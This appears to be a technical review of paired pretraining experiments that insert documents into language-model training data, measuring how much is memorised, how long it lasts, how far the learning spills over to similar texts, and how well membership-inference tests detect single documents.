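A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. If two files differ by even one bit, their fingerprints will almost certainly differ, so researchers can check whether two models with hundreds of millions of weights are identical by comparing their fingerprints.

Speck and Shepard hashed the weights of every run at step 199, just before the insertion. For each seed, the three treated models and the control had the same hash, and the hashes also matched across two machines. The eight seeds gave eight different hashes, as they should.

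Matching hashes at step 199 are direct evidence for only the first 2% of training. After the insertion, the treated model should differ from its control, so a mismatch no longer indicates an error. Still, random variation that occurs regularly would probably have shown up in the first 200 steps of 32 runs. Training one control twice and comparing the final hashes would test the remaining 98%.

This check also requires some training before the first insertion. Wei and colleagues' main treated models have insertions in practically every batch, so these models could match their controls exactly only at the very start of training.

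It is unclear whether those models start from the same weights. Wei and colleagues write that they trained the perturbed models "in the same way" as the standard ones. They report the batch size, learning rate and optimizer settings, but they give no seed and don't mention shared initial weights. The initial weights are probably shared, since GPT-NeoX reads its seed from a configuration file and there was no obvious reason to change it between the two runs. Wei and colleagues have released the configuration files, so anyone who plans to compare the models neuron by neuron can check the seeds first.

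A researcher who uses a released model as the control may download the wrong weights. For example, the default download of OLMo 2 1B is neither the checkpoint from which Banaei and colleagues started nor the final checkpoint of any of the institute's three seeded runs, so it is not the right control for the treated model.

### Checking the data

Banaei and colleagues audited their data more thoroughly than the others, probably because they had to reconstruct someone else's run. Before training, they checked all 24,081 inserted chunks against the planned text, and 20,000 random background chunks against the institute's files. They repeated a version of this check before each of the five training sessions. After training, they used the program's saved index to confirm that all 12,414 copies had been in their planned positions.

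Finding no errors in a sample of 20,000 background chunks implies, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 3 in 20,000, so some 1,800 of the 12.2 million chunks could still be wrong. But the most likely mistake, reconstructing the order incorrectly, would have put nearly every chunk in the wrong place, and even a small sample would have exposed that.

A model may not learn from a text even if the text is in the right position. The institute's program ignores chunks in which a short run of tokens repeats at least 32 times in a row, and it ignored 43 inserted chunks for this reason. Two documents that Banaei and colleagues had inserted only once had no effect on the weights, but the researchers kept both in the analysis.

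They also found that the training program didn't always follow its own configuration file. The file sets the strength of a small additional term in the loss to 0.00001, but the version they used applied 0.0001. The institute's configuration doesn't record which version of the program trained the control, so it is hard to be sure both runs used the same value.

Speck and Shepard compared the hash of each inserted passage with the hash of the planned text. This checked only the passage's 194 tokens, so they also reloaded the weights from step 199, scored the whole row again, and compared the losses with those the program had recorded during training. They would not have matched if the program had read a different row. In all 24 treated runs, the two sets of losses matched to within 0.0000043 nats on every token.

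The final measurements need the same care, because different scoring code can make two identical models score differently. Banaei and colleagues scored the treated model and the control with different attention code. To check whether this mattered, they rescored 327 documents with a single implementation at higher precision. The difference in code had added an error to their main comparison of at most 2% of the measured effect.

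### Which pair is strictest?

Speck and Shepard's pairs are by far the strictest. The runs in each pair use the same software and differ by a single row, and the hashes show that their weights matched when training reached that row. However, the pairs cover only a small model and three passages.

Banaei and colleagues' pair comes next, mainly because its data is well documented. Both models start from the same checkpoint, and the audits leave little doubt that they were trained on the same text outside the replaced chunks. The pair's known weakness is that the two runs used different hardware and software.

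On the published evidence, Wei and colleagues' pairs are the least closely matched, since they edited nearly every batch of the smaller corpus and report no check on the initial weights. But they trained both models of each pair themselves with the same library, so the arithmetic may well match more closely than in the OLMo 2 pair. They also mostly measure averages over hundreds of inserted texts, for which a looser match matters little.

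### Tools and cost

Editing tokenised data by hand is error-prone because the files contain arrays of numbers instead of readable text. Wei and colleagues wrote scripts to edit the data and later combined them into TokenSmith, an open-source tool for viewing, sampling, editing and exporting datasets used by GPT-NeoX and other training libraries derived from Nvidia's Megatron.

Their experiments took about 200,000 hours of A100 GPU time in total. Training a model on 100 billion tokens took 1,130 GPU-hours with 1 billion parameters and 7,620 with 8 billion, so a pair takes about 2,300 GPU-hours at the smaller size and 15,000 at the larger. If GPU time grows in proportion to the data, an 8-billion-parameter pair trained on 500 billion tokens would take around 76,000 GPU-hours, more than a third of the total.

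Speck and Shepard needed 9.8 hours per run, or about 20 hours for a pair and 315 for all 32 runs. They used each control for three treated models, which took a third less time than training separate pairs. Wei and colleagues could save even more, because one standard model with 1 billion parameters can serve as the control for 11 treated models, including six that differ in when the insertions appear.

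Banaei and colleagues paid for only the treated run, and could not have afforded to repeat the pretraining that came before it. A researcher who uses a free control has to accept its corpus, hardware and software as they are.

### A checklist for building a pair

1. Search the corpus for every planned text. Delete the matches from both runs' data, or drop the text.
2. Tokenise, cut and shuffle the cleaned corpus once, and save the exact sequence of batches.
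3. Draw the texts, repetition counts and positions at random, and save the plan before training.
4. Splice or replace text inside existing sequences, so that their number and length stay the same. Keep a record of the text that this pushes out.
5. Compare the edited data with the original and confirm that they differ only where planned.
6. Use the same software version, GPU model, number of GPUs and deterministic settings for both runs.
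7. Leave some training before the first insertion, and compare the hashes of the weights just before it.
8. If the budget allows, train one control twice and compare the final hashes.
9. Check the training logs for insertions that the program skipped or filtered out.
10. Score both models with the same code at the same precision.

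## What does inserted text change, and how long does the change last?

A language model can learn measurably from a single copy of a short passage, but the gain fades as training continues. Text has a clear effect on the finished model if it appears many times throughout training, or near the end. Even when only one passage is inserted, the weights of the treated and control models are much further apart at the end of training than soon after the insertion, although the gain on the passage is no longer detectable by then.

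### One passage, seen once

In their 32 GPT-2 runs, Speck and Shepard gave each treated model one 194-token passage at training step 200 of 9,536. The passage was an account of Jimmie Nicol, a matching account of the invented Gizmo Harrington, or a string of random keyboard characters.

At each seed, the two prose-trained models, one trained on Nicol's story and the other on Harrington's, served as references for each other. The rest of the inserted row is the same for both models, so comparing them isolates what each learned from its passage.

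Before the insertion, the paired models predicted each passage exactly equally well. Fifty steps after it, the model that had seen the Harrington passage predicted it better by 0.0389 nats per token, and the model that had seen the Nicol passage predicted that one better by 0.0437 nats per token. Both gains were positive for all eight seeds. A gain of 0.0389 nats makes each token about 4% more probable, which over 194 tokens makes the whole passage nearly 2,000 times more probable, though still extremely improbable. Nicol's few mentions elsewhere in the corpus made no detectable difference to how much the models learned.

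By the final step, the gains were +0.0095 nats for Harrington and −0.0093 for Nicol, and neither differed detectably from zero. For Harrington, the minimum detectable effect (the smallest true effect that the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting) was 0.0249 nats. Speck and Shepard would therefore very probably have noticed if Harrington's full gain had lasted, but they could easily have missed it if only half had lasted.

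For Nicol, the minimum detectable effect was 0.0792 nats, almost twice the original gain of 0.0437 nats. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to +0.05 nats, which includes that gain. The paper's title, *Learned, Then Lost*, is therefore well supported for only one of the two passages. Speck and Shepard also report no scores between step 249 and the end, so the loss could have taken a few hundred steps or several thousand.

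Comparing each treated model with its control would have led to the opposite conclusion. The largest such difference at the final step, 0.052 nats, appeared at all eight seeds and came from models scored on a passage they had never seen. Speck and Shepard attribute it to drift that the treated runs share. A researcher with only one treated model and its control could mistake this drift for memory, unless they also scored similar text that neither model had seen.

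### How far the weights move

Ten steps after the insertion, the training losses of the treated and control models on the same batches differed by about 0.00007 nats. The gap grew more than a hundredfold, to about 0.01 nats around step 300, then slowly shrank to about 0.0015 by the end. The curves looked alike throughout, whether the inserted text was prose or random characters.

For the Harrington passage, the straight-line distance between the treated and control models, calculated over all 124 million weights, was 1.4 at step 249, 8.7 at step 299, 220 at step 5,049 and 237 at the end. The seed floor, which is the final distance between two control models with different seeds, was about 533.

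Speck and Shepard mainly measured the interpolation loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises when two models' final weights are mixed. They measured it on held-out text at 21 evenly spaced mixing proportions. The barrier is low if the models lie in the same basin, a region of weight space where the loss stays low.

| Models compared | Barrier in nats, mean ± standard deviation | Mean weight distance |
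|---|---|---|
| Harrington model and its control | 0.1530 ± 0.0161 | 236.9 |
| Nicol model and its control | 0.1462 ± 0.0236 | 233.4 |
| Random-character model and its control | 0.1445 ± 0.0245 | 234.8 |
| Two controls with different seeds | 4.9303 ± 0.2875 | 532.9 |

On average, the treated models differed from their controls by 44.1% of the seed floor in weight distance, but only 3.0% in barrier. The inserted row moved the model a long way but left it in the same basin.

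Neither measurement depended detectably on the content of the passage. In Speck and Shepard's main registered test, the Harrington and Nicol barriers differed by 0.0068 nats (p = 0.51). The minimum detectable effect was 0.032 nats, about a fifth of the barrier's size, so the test could have missed a smaller effect of content. The two groups' losses on held-out text differed by 0.0004 nats, and the similarity between treated and control activations was practically the same for both passages at every layer.

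They had registered this as a comparison of a true passage with a false one, but after seeing the result they reframed it as a comparison of a familiar subject with an unfamiliar one. The experiment can't separate truth from familiarity, since Nicol's story is both true and present in the corpus. The result was null under either description, so the reframing didn't make it a positive one.

### Why weight distance is a poor measure of influence

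Weight distance was a misleading measure of influence at both ends of training, if influence means a change in what a model does. At step 249, the model had clearly learned the Harrington passage, but the distance was less than 1% of its final value. By the last step, the distance had reached its maximum and the gain on the passage was no longer detectable.

Weight distance counts every change to every weight, whether or not it affects predictions. Training also amplifies small differences, whatever their source, as Kwok and colleagues found when they changed a single weight. Most of the final distance probably comes from this amplification, which would explain why random characters moved the weights as far as prose did. Speck and Shepard warn that using weight changes to verify unlearning has the same problem.

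The first percentage, 44.1%, is about 15 times the second, 3.0%, but their scales aren't quite comparable, and the mismatch suggests that the true gap is wider. Models with different seeds arrange their internal units differently, which inflates the distance between them and makes 44.1% too low. The worst mixtures of these models had a loss of about 8.1 nats, and guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives 10.8, so the barrier had limited room to grow. That limit may have kept the seed floor for the barrier too low, which would make 3.0% too high.

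### How much variance pairing saved

The standard deviations in the table show how strongly the Harrington and Nicol barriers were correlated across seeds. The difference between the two barriers at each seed had a standard deviation of 0.0277, so by the formula for the variance of a paired difference,

0.0277² = 0.0161² + 0.0236² − 2ρ × 0.0161 × 0.0236

The left side is 0.000767 and the first two terms on the right add up to 0.000816, a difference of 0.000049. Dividing that difference by 0.000760 gives a correlation ρ of about 0.06. Comparing the passages within each seed therefore reduced the variance by only 6%.

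But eight seeds are too few to measure a correlation well. The usual 95% confidence interval around 0.06 runs from about −0.67 to 0.74, so pairing might reduce variance considerably in a larger experiment. Speck and Shepard's advice to add passages rather than seeds holds either way, because adding seeds can't show whether a result applies to other texts.

### Repetition and dilution

Inserting a single copy of a text early in training is a very weak intervention. Wei and colleagues inserted texts up to 256 times throughout training and found much stronger effects.

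One of their tests ranks texts by the model's loss. The table shows how often a text from the training data had a lower loss than a held-out text of the same kind. Guessing would give 50%. All the models in the table trained on 500 billion tokens, and the control's training data included none of the texts. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Text and model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
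|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book passages, 8B treated | 54% | 56% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Book passages, 1B treated | 52% | 50% | 55% | 73% | 100% |
| Book passages, 8B control | 52% | 49% | 50% | 54% | 55% |
| Biographies, 8B treated | 54% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Biographies, 1B treated | 51% | 56% | 70% | 93% | 100% |
| Biographies, 8B control | 49% | 50% | 52% | 49% | 52% |
| MMLU questions, 8B treated | 53% | 63% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
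| MMLU questions, 1B treated | 50% | 52% | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| MMLU questions, 8B control | 51% | 50% | 51% | 46% | 48% |

The control should score 50%, so its deviations from 50% show how much scores vary by chance. On book passages inserted once, the larger treated model scores 54%, barely above the control's 52%. With 16 copies, it scores clearly above chance on all three kinds of text, and with 64 its scores are nearly perfect. The smaller model needs about four times as many copies to score similarly.

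These rankings use only the treated model's loss, so they may understate the trace that a single copy leaves. Subtracting the control model's score greatly improved Banaei and colleagues' ranking, and Wei and colleagues' standard models could serve as controls for the same subtraction.

Wei and colleagues use the term "dilution" for the weaker memorisation that results when the same insertions go into a larger corpus. On nearly all tasks, memorisation by the 8-billion-parameter models rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus had 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. They give the example of a password that appears once, which a model memorises better when the corpus is smaller. In the 100-billion-token corpus, a single copy was enough to raise the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three of the inserted test sets.

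They recommend dilution as a way to reduce memorisation of sensitive data. The experiment doesn't show exactly why dilution works, because in a corpus five times larger the copies are further apart and the model also trains, on average, for five times as many steps after the last copy.

The number of copies needed to leave a detectable trace also depends on the measurement. When Wikipedia passages were inserted into the smaller corpus, the effect on the 8-billion-parameter model's loss was significant at 4 copies, but the effect on its ability to continue a passage word for word was significant only at 16. The insertions hardly changed overall ability. On ARC, a set of school science questions that wasn't inserted, the treated and control 1-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens both scored 40% on the harder part and 72% on the easier part.

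### Early and late insertion

Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens to separate timing from repetition. Two received all the insertions in either the first or second half of training, and the other four each received them in a single quarter.

The model trained on the inserted texts only in the first quarter of the run had not memorised them by the end, even though some had appeared 256 times. The model trained on them only in the last quarter memorised more than the usual treated model, whose copies were spread over the whole run.

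For texts inserted 256 times, Wei and colleagues used checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps to track the log-likelihood of Wikipedia passages and the model's preference for the version of a sentence it had seen over a paraphrase. In all four quarter-length runs, both rose during the insertions, peaked when the insertions ended and then declined. The model that received the texts in the first quarter had therefore learned them, then forgotten them over the remaining 36,000 steps.

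The learning rate also differs between quarters. According to the published schedule, it was about 0.00036 at the end of the first quarter and fell from about 0.0001 to 0.00004 during the last. The late copies left the stronger trace even though the model trained on them at a much lower learning rate. The low rate may have helped, because it also limits how much later text can overwrite that trace. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of recency.

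Wei and colleagues conclude that developers should place sensitive data early in training. This seems reasonable for text that a developer can't remove. But they tested early placement only on 1-billion-parameter models, and the 8-billion-parameter models memorised more from the same number of copies. They also describe their tests as lower bounds on what a model has memorised, so a failure to extract a text doesn't prove that the model has retained none of it.

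### Wording, facts and formats

Repeating a text word for word could teach a model the wording without teaching it the facts. To test this, Wei and colleagues trained two more treated models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on data in which a new paraphrase replaced each repeated copy of a biography or MMLU question. A program checked that every paraphrased biography still contained all the personal details.

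Given a biography with one detail missing and a list of options to fill it, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies chose correctly 100% of the time, and the one trained on paraphrases 89%. But given only the person's name, the paraphrase-trained model did better on biographies repeated many times. Varied wording seems to have made the facts easier to retrieve from an unfamiliar prompt. This advantage depended on model size and the form of the question, and the 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases could not generate the details.

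The MMLU results were much weaker. Both paraphrase-trained models answered the original questions at chance level, even though they had trained on reworded versions with the answers. Their control models were also close to chance (25% and 28%, where guessing gives 25%), and the test may not detect what a model has learned if the model can barely handle the multiple-choice format.

The format of inserted test items mattered even when their wording was copied exactly. Wei and colleagues inserted some items from WinoGrande, a test of what an ambiguous word refers to, as multiple-choice questions. When these items were presented as sentences with a gap to fill, the models trained on them did worse than on items they had never seen. WinoGrande items come in nearly identical pairs with opposite answers. After training on one item of a pair, the models did worse on the other than on unrelated unseen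 items. The models had apparently memorised the answers and applied them to sentences where those answers were wrong.

### Interference between insertions

Wei and colleagues' single-area runs showed almost no interference between copyright, privacy and test questions, but interference within an area can be severe. ELLie, a test of how models understand sentences with omitted words, contains many items that share a first sentence and differ only in the question. Random assignment put some of these items in the training data up to 16 times and held others out. The control models scored close to 0%, while the treated models scored more than 50% even on the held-out items, because their training data contained nearly the same text. Wei and colleagues conclude that ELLie is unusable for measuring dilution. Random assignment prevents bias in which texts enter training, but it doesn't make related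 texts independent.

### The course of forgetting

An earlier experiment tracked learning and forgetting step by step. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters from saved checkpoints. They inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, either once, ten times verbatim, or ten times in different paraphrases, with the repeats 100 steps apart.

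The log-probability of the inserted facts rose after each exposure, usually over several steps, because the optimizer carries part of each batch's effect into the following updates. It then fell until the next exposure. To measure the fall, Chang and colleagues defined retainability, the fraction of the gain that remains t steps after its peak:

R(t) = [ℓ(peak + t) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)]

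Here ℓ is the log-probability of the tested phrase, and "before" is the point just before the model first saw the passage. When they plotted R against the logarithm of t, it fell in a nearly straight line, so that between any two times

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log(t₂/t₁)

They call this a power law, though strictly it is logarithmic decay. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the decay constant a was between 0.14 and 0.26. They don't give the base of the logarithm, but base 10 is the only common choice that fits gains lasting a thousand steps or more. If the base is 10, a model with a = 0.25 loses a quarter of the original gain between steps 10 and 100 after the peak, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000.

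Exact copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, but those gains decayed faster. At the checkpoint with 500 billion tokens of prior training, the decay constants for the original wording were 0.25 with exact copies and 0.21 with paraphrases. By the end of the measurements, the gains were similar. Larger models gained more from each exposure, which is consistent with Wei and colleagues' results, but more prior training did not increase the gain.

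Batch size also had a large effect. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the model learned more from each exposure but forgot it much faster. Measured in tokens, the point at which the model was projected to have forgotten everything it learned from the exposure came dozens of times sooner.

Chang and colleagues infer a learnability threshold from these curves, which is the maximum interval between exposures at which a model can still learn a fact. If the fact recurs within that interval, its gains accumulate until the model can state it. Otherwise, each gain disappears before the next exposure, however long training continues. This could explain why models know little about rare subjects, but Chang and colleagues obtained the threshold by extending their fitted lines and did not observe it directly.

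They also compared each model with its own earlier state and had no control branch, so their measurements include whatever the model learned from the ordinary training data in the meantime. This hardly matters for a sharp rise right after an exposure to invented facts, but it makes small gains that remain thousands of steps later harder to interpret.

### Which insertions leave a trace at the end?

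Speck and Shepard reported a null result, while Wei and colleagues found strong memorisation. These results are compatible given how many copies each model saw and how long it trained after the last one. For copies spread at random, the table gives the average number of steps after the last copy, calculated from the run's length.

| Insertion | Steps after the last copy | Trace in the finished model |
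|---|---|---|
| 1 copy at step 200, GPT-2 124M | 9,335 | No detectable gain on the passage, but a large weight distance |
| Up to 256 copies in the first quarter, 1B | At least 36,000 | Not memorised |
| Up to 256 copies in the last quarter, 1B | At most 12,000 | Stronger than with copies spread over the run |
| 1 copy at a random point, 8B, 500 billion tokens | About 119,000 | Barely above chance in the loss ranking |
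| 16 copies spread over the run, 8B, 500 billion tokens | About 14,000 | Clear in the loss ranking |
| 64 copies spread over the run, 8B, 500 billion tokens | About 3,700 | Near-perfect loss ranking |

Neither number alone is enough to predict whether a trace will remain. The model with 16 spread copies had a clear trace, even though it trained for longer after its last copy than the GPT-2 models did after theirs. The trace of even 256 copies can fade if enough training follows, as it did in the first-quarter model. The rise from 1 copy to 64 is gradual, without the sharp threshold that Chang and colleagues propose. However, random spacing would blur such a threshold, because some texts happen to have a copy near the end.

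Other conditions in Speck and Shepard's experiment also favoured forgetting. Their batch of 256 rows is closer to the smaller of the two sizes that Chang and colleagues tried. When the passage appeared, their model had trained on only about 52 million tokens and the learning rate was at its peak, so the next batches could change the weights a great deal. Chang and colleagues found that even after about 170 billion tokens, the smaller OLMo model learned facts much less steadily than it did later. They suggest that a model may need a minimum amount of training before it can learn facts reliably.

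The best time to insert text therefore depends on what the researchers want to measure. Speck and Shepard list earlier insertion among the changes that could make effects easier to detect. This makes sense for weight distance and the barrier, since small disturbances grow most when they occur early. But researchers can only test whether an interpretability method finds a stored text, or whether an unlearning method removes it, if the finished model has kept the text, so repeated or late insertions work better for those tests.

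## Does the difference come from the inserted document or from its subject matter?

The difference comes from both. When Banaei and colleagues inserted documents into the training data of OLMo 2 1B, the treated model also got better at predicting similar documents that neither it nor the control model had seen. For arXiv papers, this general improvement was larger than the extra gain from training on the particular paper. Subtracting the control model's score from the treated model's therefore overstates the effect of a single document.

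### The held-out partner

To separate the two effects, Banaei and colleagues paired documents and inserted only one from each pair into the training data. Most candidates were arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. Within each source, the researchers sorted the candidates into four length bands, ranked each band by how hard the text was for the starting checkpoint, and paired neighbours in the ranking. They made 7,814 pairs, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair was inserted and which became the held-out partner.

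Writing τ(d) for the gain of document d (its log-likelihood per token under the treated model minus that under the control), the estimated effect of insertion over N pairs is

effect = (1/N) Σ [τ(inserted document) − τ(held-out partner)]

The subtraction inside τ removes most of the effect of the document's difficulty, since a hard document is hard for both models. Subtracting the partner's gain then removes whatever the treated model learned about documents of that kind. Partners still differ in ways that matching cannot remove, but the coin flip makes these differences equally likely to favour either document, so they average out over many pairs.

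The main results come from 4,832 pairs of real documents that the models hadn't seen before, with each inserted document added once. The average effect was 0.0221 nats per token (95% interval 0.0212 to 0.0229), so a single copy made each token of the document about 2% more probable on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. If insertion did nothing, each pair's difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, and the average would be close to zero. The observed average is 40 standard deviations from zero under that assumption.

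### Spillover

The held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token on average from spillover, even though the treated model never trained on them. The inserted arXiv papers gained 0.0232 nats more than their held-out partners, for a total of about 0.0653 nats. Roughly two thirds of that total would have occurred even if random assignment had held those papers out instead.

The same sum gives different results for other sources. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

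| Source | Tokens inserted | Gain of held-out documents | Further gain from one insertion | Spillover as a share of the raw gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 60.8 million | 0.0421 | 0.0232 | 64% |
| Wikipedia pages | 1.6 million | 0.0107 | 0.018 | 37% |
| StackExchange posts | 0.8 million | 0.0066 | 0.0251 | 21% |

About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, and arXiv papers also had by far the largest spillover. Spillover didn't always grow with the amount of similar text, though. Banaei and colleagues inserted about 4 million tokens of edited Wikipedia pages, more than for the ordinary Wikipedia pages in the table, but edited pages that were never inserted gained only 0.0044 nats. Both models had already trained on earlier versions of those pages, which may have left less to learn. The researchers report only that spillover exists and how large it was.

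"Subject matter" is also an imprecise term for what carries over from inserted papers to held-out ones. A model trained on thousands of arXiv papers can learn physics, but it can also learn their layout, their citation habits and the LaTeX syntax for equations. Held-out papers share all of this with the inserted ones, and the experiment doesn't separate content from style.

The two runs used different hardware and partly different code, which might account for part of the spillover. One comparison suggests that this part is small. The Allen Institute ran the same training stage a second time with a different data order and on 64 GPUs instead of 256. On documents that neither of the institute's runs had seen, the two models differed by only 0.0001 nats on average, so changing the data order and GPU count gave neither model an overall advantage. The treated model, by contrast, gained 0.0243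 nats on the held-out partners. The institute's two runs used the same code, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of the remaining software differences.

Spillover also appears in *Hubble*, where the experimenters trained both models of each pair themselves. Wei and colleagues found that the treated models assigned a higher likelihood than the controls did to held-out synthetic biographies. All the biographies follow one template, so a model trained on hundreds of them could more easily predict the sentences in a new one. The drift shared by Speck and Shepard's treated models is a similar problem, and comparing two treated models removed it, much as a held-out partner does.

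If Banaei and colleagues had compared the gains of inserted documents with zero instead of with those of their partners, the main effect would have looked about twice as large. More data wouldn't have corrected this, since spillover shifts every document from a source in the same direction. In one test, they compared 13 arXiv papers that the treated model had never seen with StackExchange posts, which served as the examples of unseen text. More than 99.9% of the time, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data.

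### How much of the effect depends on the exact text

Even a gain specific to one document may depend on the format of the text the model was trained on. For 278 pairs of arXiv papers, Banaei and colleagues took the inserted paper's text from its LaTeX source and its partner's text from a PDF. They acknowledge that this was a mistake. The two groups could be distinguished using the control model alone, so a difference in gains might reflect only the format.

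They then scored both documents in each of 271 pairs, as LaTeX text and as PDF text. The effect on the PDF text was 35% of the effect on the LaTeX text, the format used in training, with a wide interval from 10% to 53%. Some of what the model learned carried over to another rendering of the same paper, but probably less than half.

### From an average effect to a decision about one document

Membership inference means deciding, from a model's behaviour, whether a particular text was in its training data. Copyright holders and people who check for leaked test questions both want to do this. A membership test gives each document a score and flags those above a threshold. Two rates describe the result:

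- The true-positive rate is the share of training documents that the test flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of other documents that it flags by mistake.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting one against the other gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under this curve (AUC) measures how well the test performs across all thresholds. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen document outside the training data, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The ranking percentages from *Hubble* and the OLMo 2 experiment in earlier sections are AUCs.

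A test can have a respectable AUC and still be useless for accusing anyone of training on a particular document, because the AUC also counts thresholds at which the test would flag a large share of documents that were not in the training data. Banaei and colleagues therefore also report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

With the matched control, the AUC was 0.767, but at 1% false positives the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents. At 0.1% false positives it caught 0.19%, compared with 0.1% for random flagging. Insertion shifts the whole population slightly, with no separate group of obviously memorised documents. The shift averages 0.0221 nats, which is smaller than its standard deviation across pairs, 0.0309.

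The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common training documents are among those tested. If someone screens 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data, a test with these rates would flag about 8 of the 200 and nearly 1,000 of the others, so less than 1% of flags would be correct. If half of the documents had been in the training data, 79% of flags would be correct.

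Spillover explains part of this poor performance. The test used one threshold for all sources, and the unseen documents with the highest scores were mostly arXiv papers, so StackExchange posts had to exceed a threshold determined mainly by arXiv scores. With a separate threshold for each source, the overall true-positive rate rose to 16.5%, with rates of 52.0% for StackExchange posts and 5.5% for full arXiv papers.

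Insertion had almost the same average effect on these two kinds of document (0.0251 and 0.0232 nats), so the size of the effect can't account for the gap. StackExchange posts are short and often formulaic, and their scores vary much less than those of arXiv papers. The gains of arXiv papers vary widely, perhaps partly because 60.8 million tokens of other papers helped some more than others.

That last source of noise wouldn't exist if the researchers had inserted only one document. Their detection rates therefore apply to a model trained on all 7,814 documents together, and a lone insertion might be easier to detect with an equally close control.

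### Getting more out of each score

A long document gives a more reliable average than a short one, so Banaei and colleagues also divided each document's gain by an estimate of its standard error. With this standardised score, the AUC was almost unchanged at 0.778. The true-positive rate at 1% false positives rose to 8.8% with a single threshold for all sources, and to 31.4% with a separate threshold for each source.

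Scoring more of a long document soon stops improving the AUC. For arXiv papers of at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC was 0.587 on the first 16 tokens and 0.726 on the first 4,096. Scoring the rest of the paper added 0.003. Extra tokens reduce only the variance that comes from random variation between tokens, which is 9% of the total in the arXiv results and 45% for the shorter Wikipedia and StackExchange texts.

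The researchers originally planned only the plain subtraction of the control's score. The standardised score, the thresholds for each source and several later analyses were exploratory. They tested only scores based on token probabilities, so a method that uses gradients or internal activations might find evidence that these scores miss.

### Why a dozen documents are enough

Averaging over documents works much better, because most of the variation between them cancels. The average difference within a pair is 0.71 of its standard deviation. For a one-sided test at the 5% level to succeed 80% of the time, the number of pairs n has to satisfy

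n ≥ ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

where 1.645 is the cutoff for the 5% level and 0.842 is the extra margin needed for 80% power. That gives 13 pairs. When Banaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 13 pairs from their results, the test succeeded in 81% of the draws. With the standardised score, 7 pairs were enough.

So a publisher with a few dozen articles could have good evidence that a model was trained on the collection, even if it couldn't show this for any single article. But the calculation assumes that the publisher also has comparable articles that were certainly not in the training data, and a control almost as close as this one. Without comparable articles, spillover can produce a false positive, as it did with the 13 arXiv papers.

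### Detection without a control

Most people who want to test a model have no control model to compare it with. On the same 4,832 pairs, the treated model's log-likelihood alone gave an AUC of 0.519. The best other score that needs no second model reached 0.566. It compares each token's log-probability with its expected value under the model's predictions at that position.

Wei and colleagues used *Hubble* to build a benchmark for attacks that try to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. They randomly assigned how many times each text was inserted, including zero, which makes the comparison fair because the inserted and never-inserted texts come from the same source. Older benchmarks often compared Wikipedia pages from before and after a model's training cutoff, so an attack could succeed by detecting dates.

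They tried four attacks: the loss itself, the loss adjusted for how well the text compresses, and two scores based only on the tokens least likely under the model. For texts inserted once, the AUCs were 0.52 to 0.58 for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens and 0.50 to 0.52 for the 1-billion-parameter model. They were 0.48 to 0.52 for the larger control model, which was trained on none of the texts. As with the loss rankings described earlier, the attacks worked much better on repeated texts.

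In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report somewhat higher figures for the OLMo 2 family. They matched training documents and outside documents on quality, date and vocabulary, then tried 15 attacks that need no labelled examples and 3 that do. The best attack of each type had an average AUC of 0.68. Much of this success came from curated maths problems. The best attack without labelled examples averaged 0.78 on data from the middle stage of training, which includes those problems, but only 0.59 on pretraining data. Unlike Banaei and colleagues, they didn't match documents on how difficult they were for the model, which may also have helped the attacks.

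Shi and colleagues then deliberately mismatched the two groups, and the AUCs changed by up to 0.42. A published success rate can therefore depend more on how researchers chose the documents than on the attack.

More controls don't seem to make single documents easy to detect either. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of GPT-2-style models with up to 1 billion weights on random halves of a web dataset. For each model they attacked, they used 128 reference models to estimate how it would score a document with and without training on it. When the attacked model had trained for one pass on a typical amount of data for its size, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. Using 256 reference models instead of 128 improved it by only 0.2%.

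Their AUCs are lower than the 0.767 for OLMo 2 even though they used far more reference models. But the two experiments differ in model, text and stage of training, so we can't tell from these numbers which method is better. In both, a single exposure was hard to detect even when the attacker had much better references than an outsider could normally get.

### Does the control need the same data order?

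Banaei and colleagues repeated their analysis with the institute's other run as the control. That run starts from the same checkpoint and uses the same data mixture, but in a different order. They also tried the starting checkpoint, which hadn't been trained on any of the 50 billion tokens.

| Control | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives, one threshold | Detected at 1% false positives, a threshold for each source | Pairs needed for a collection |
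|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data order | 0.767 | 3.8% | 16.5% | 13 |
| Different data order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 8.2% | 14 |
| Starting checkpoint | 0.603 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 87 |

The estimated effect was 0.0221 nats with either data order. The AUC was 0.245 above chance using the control with the different order, which is 92% of the 0.267 margin using the matched control.

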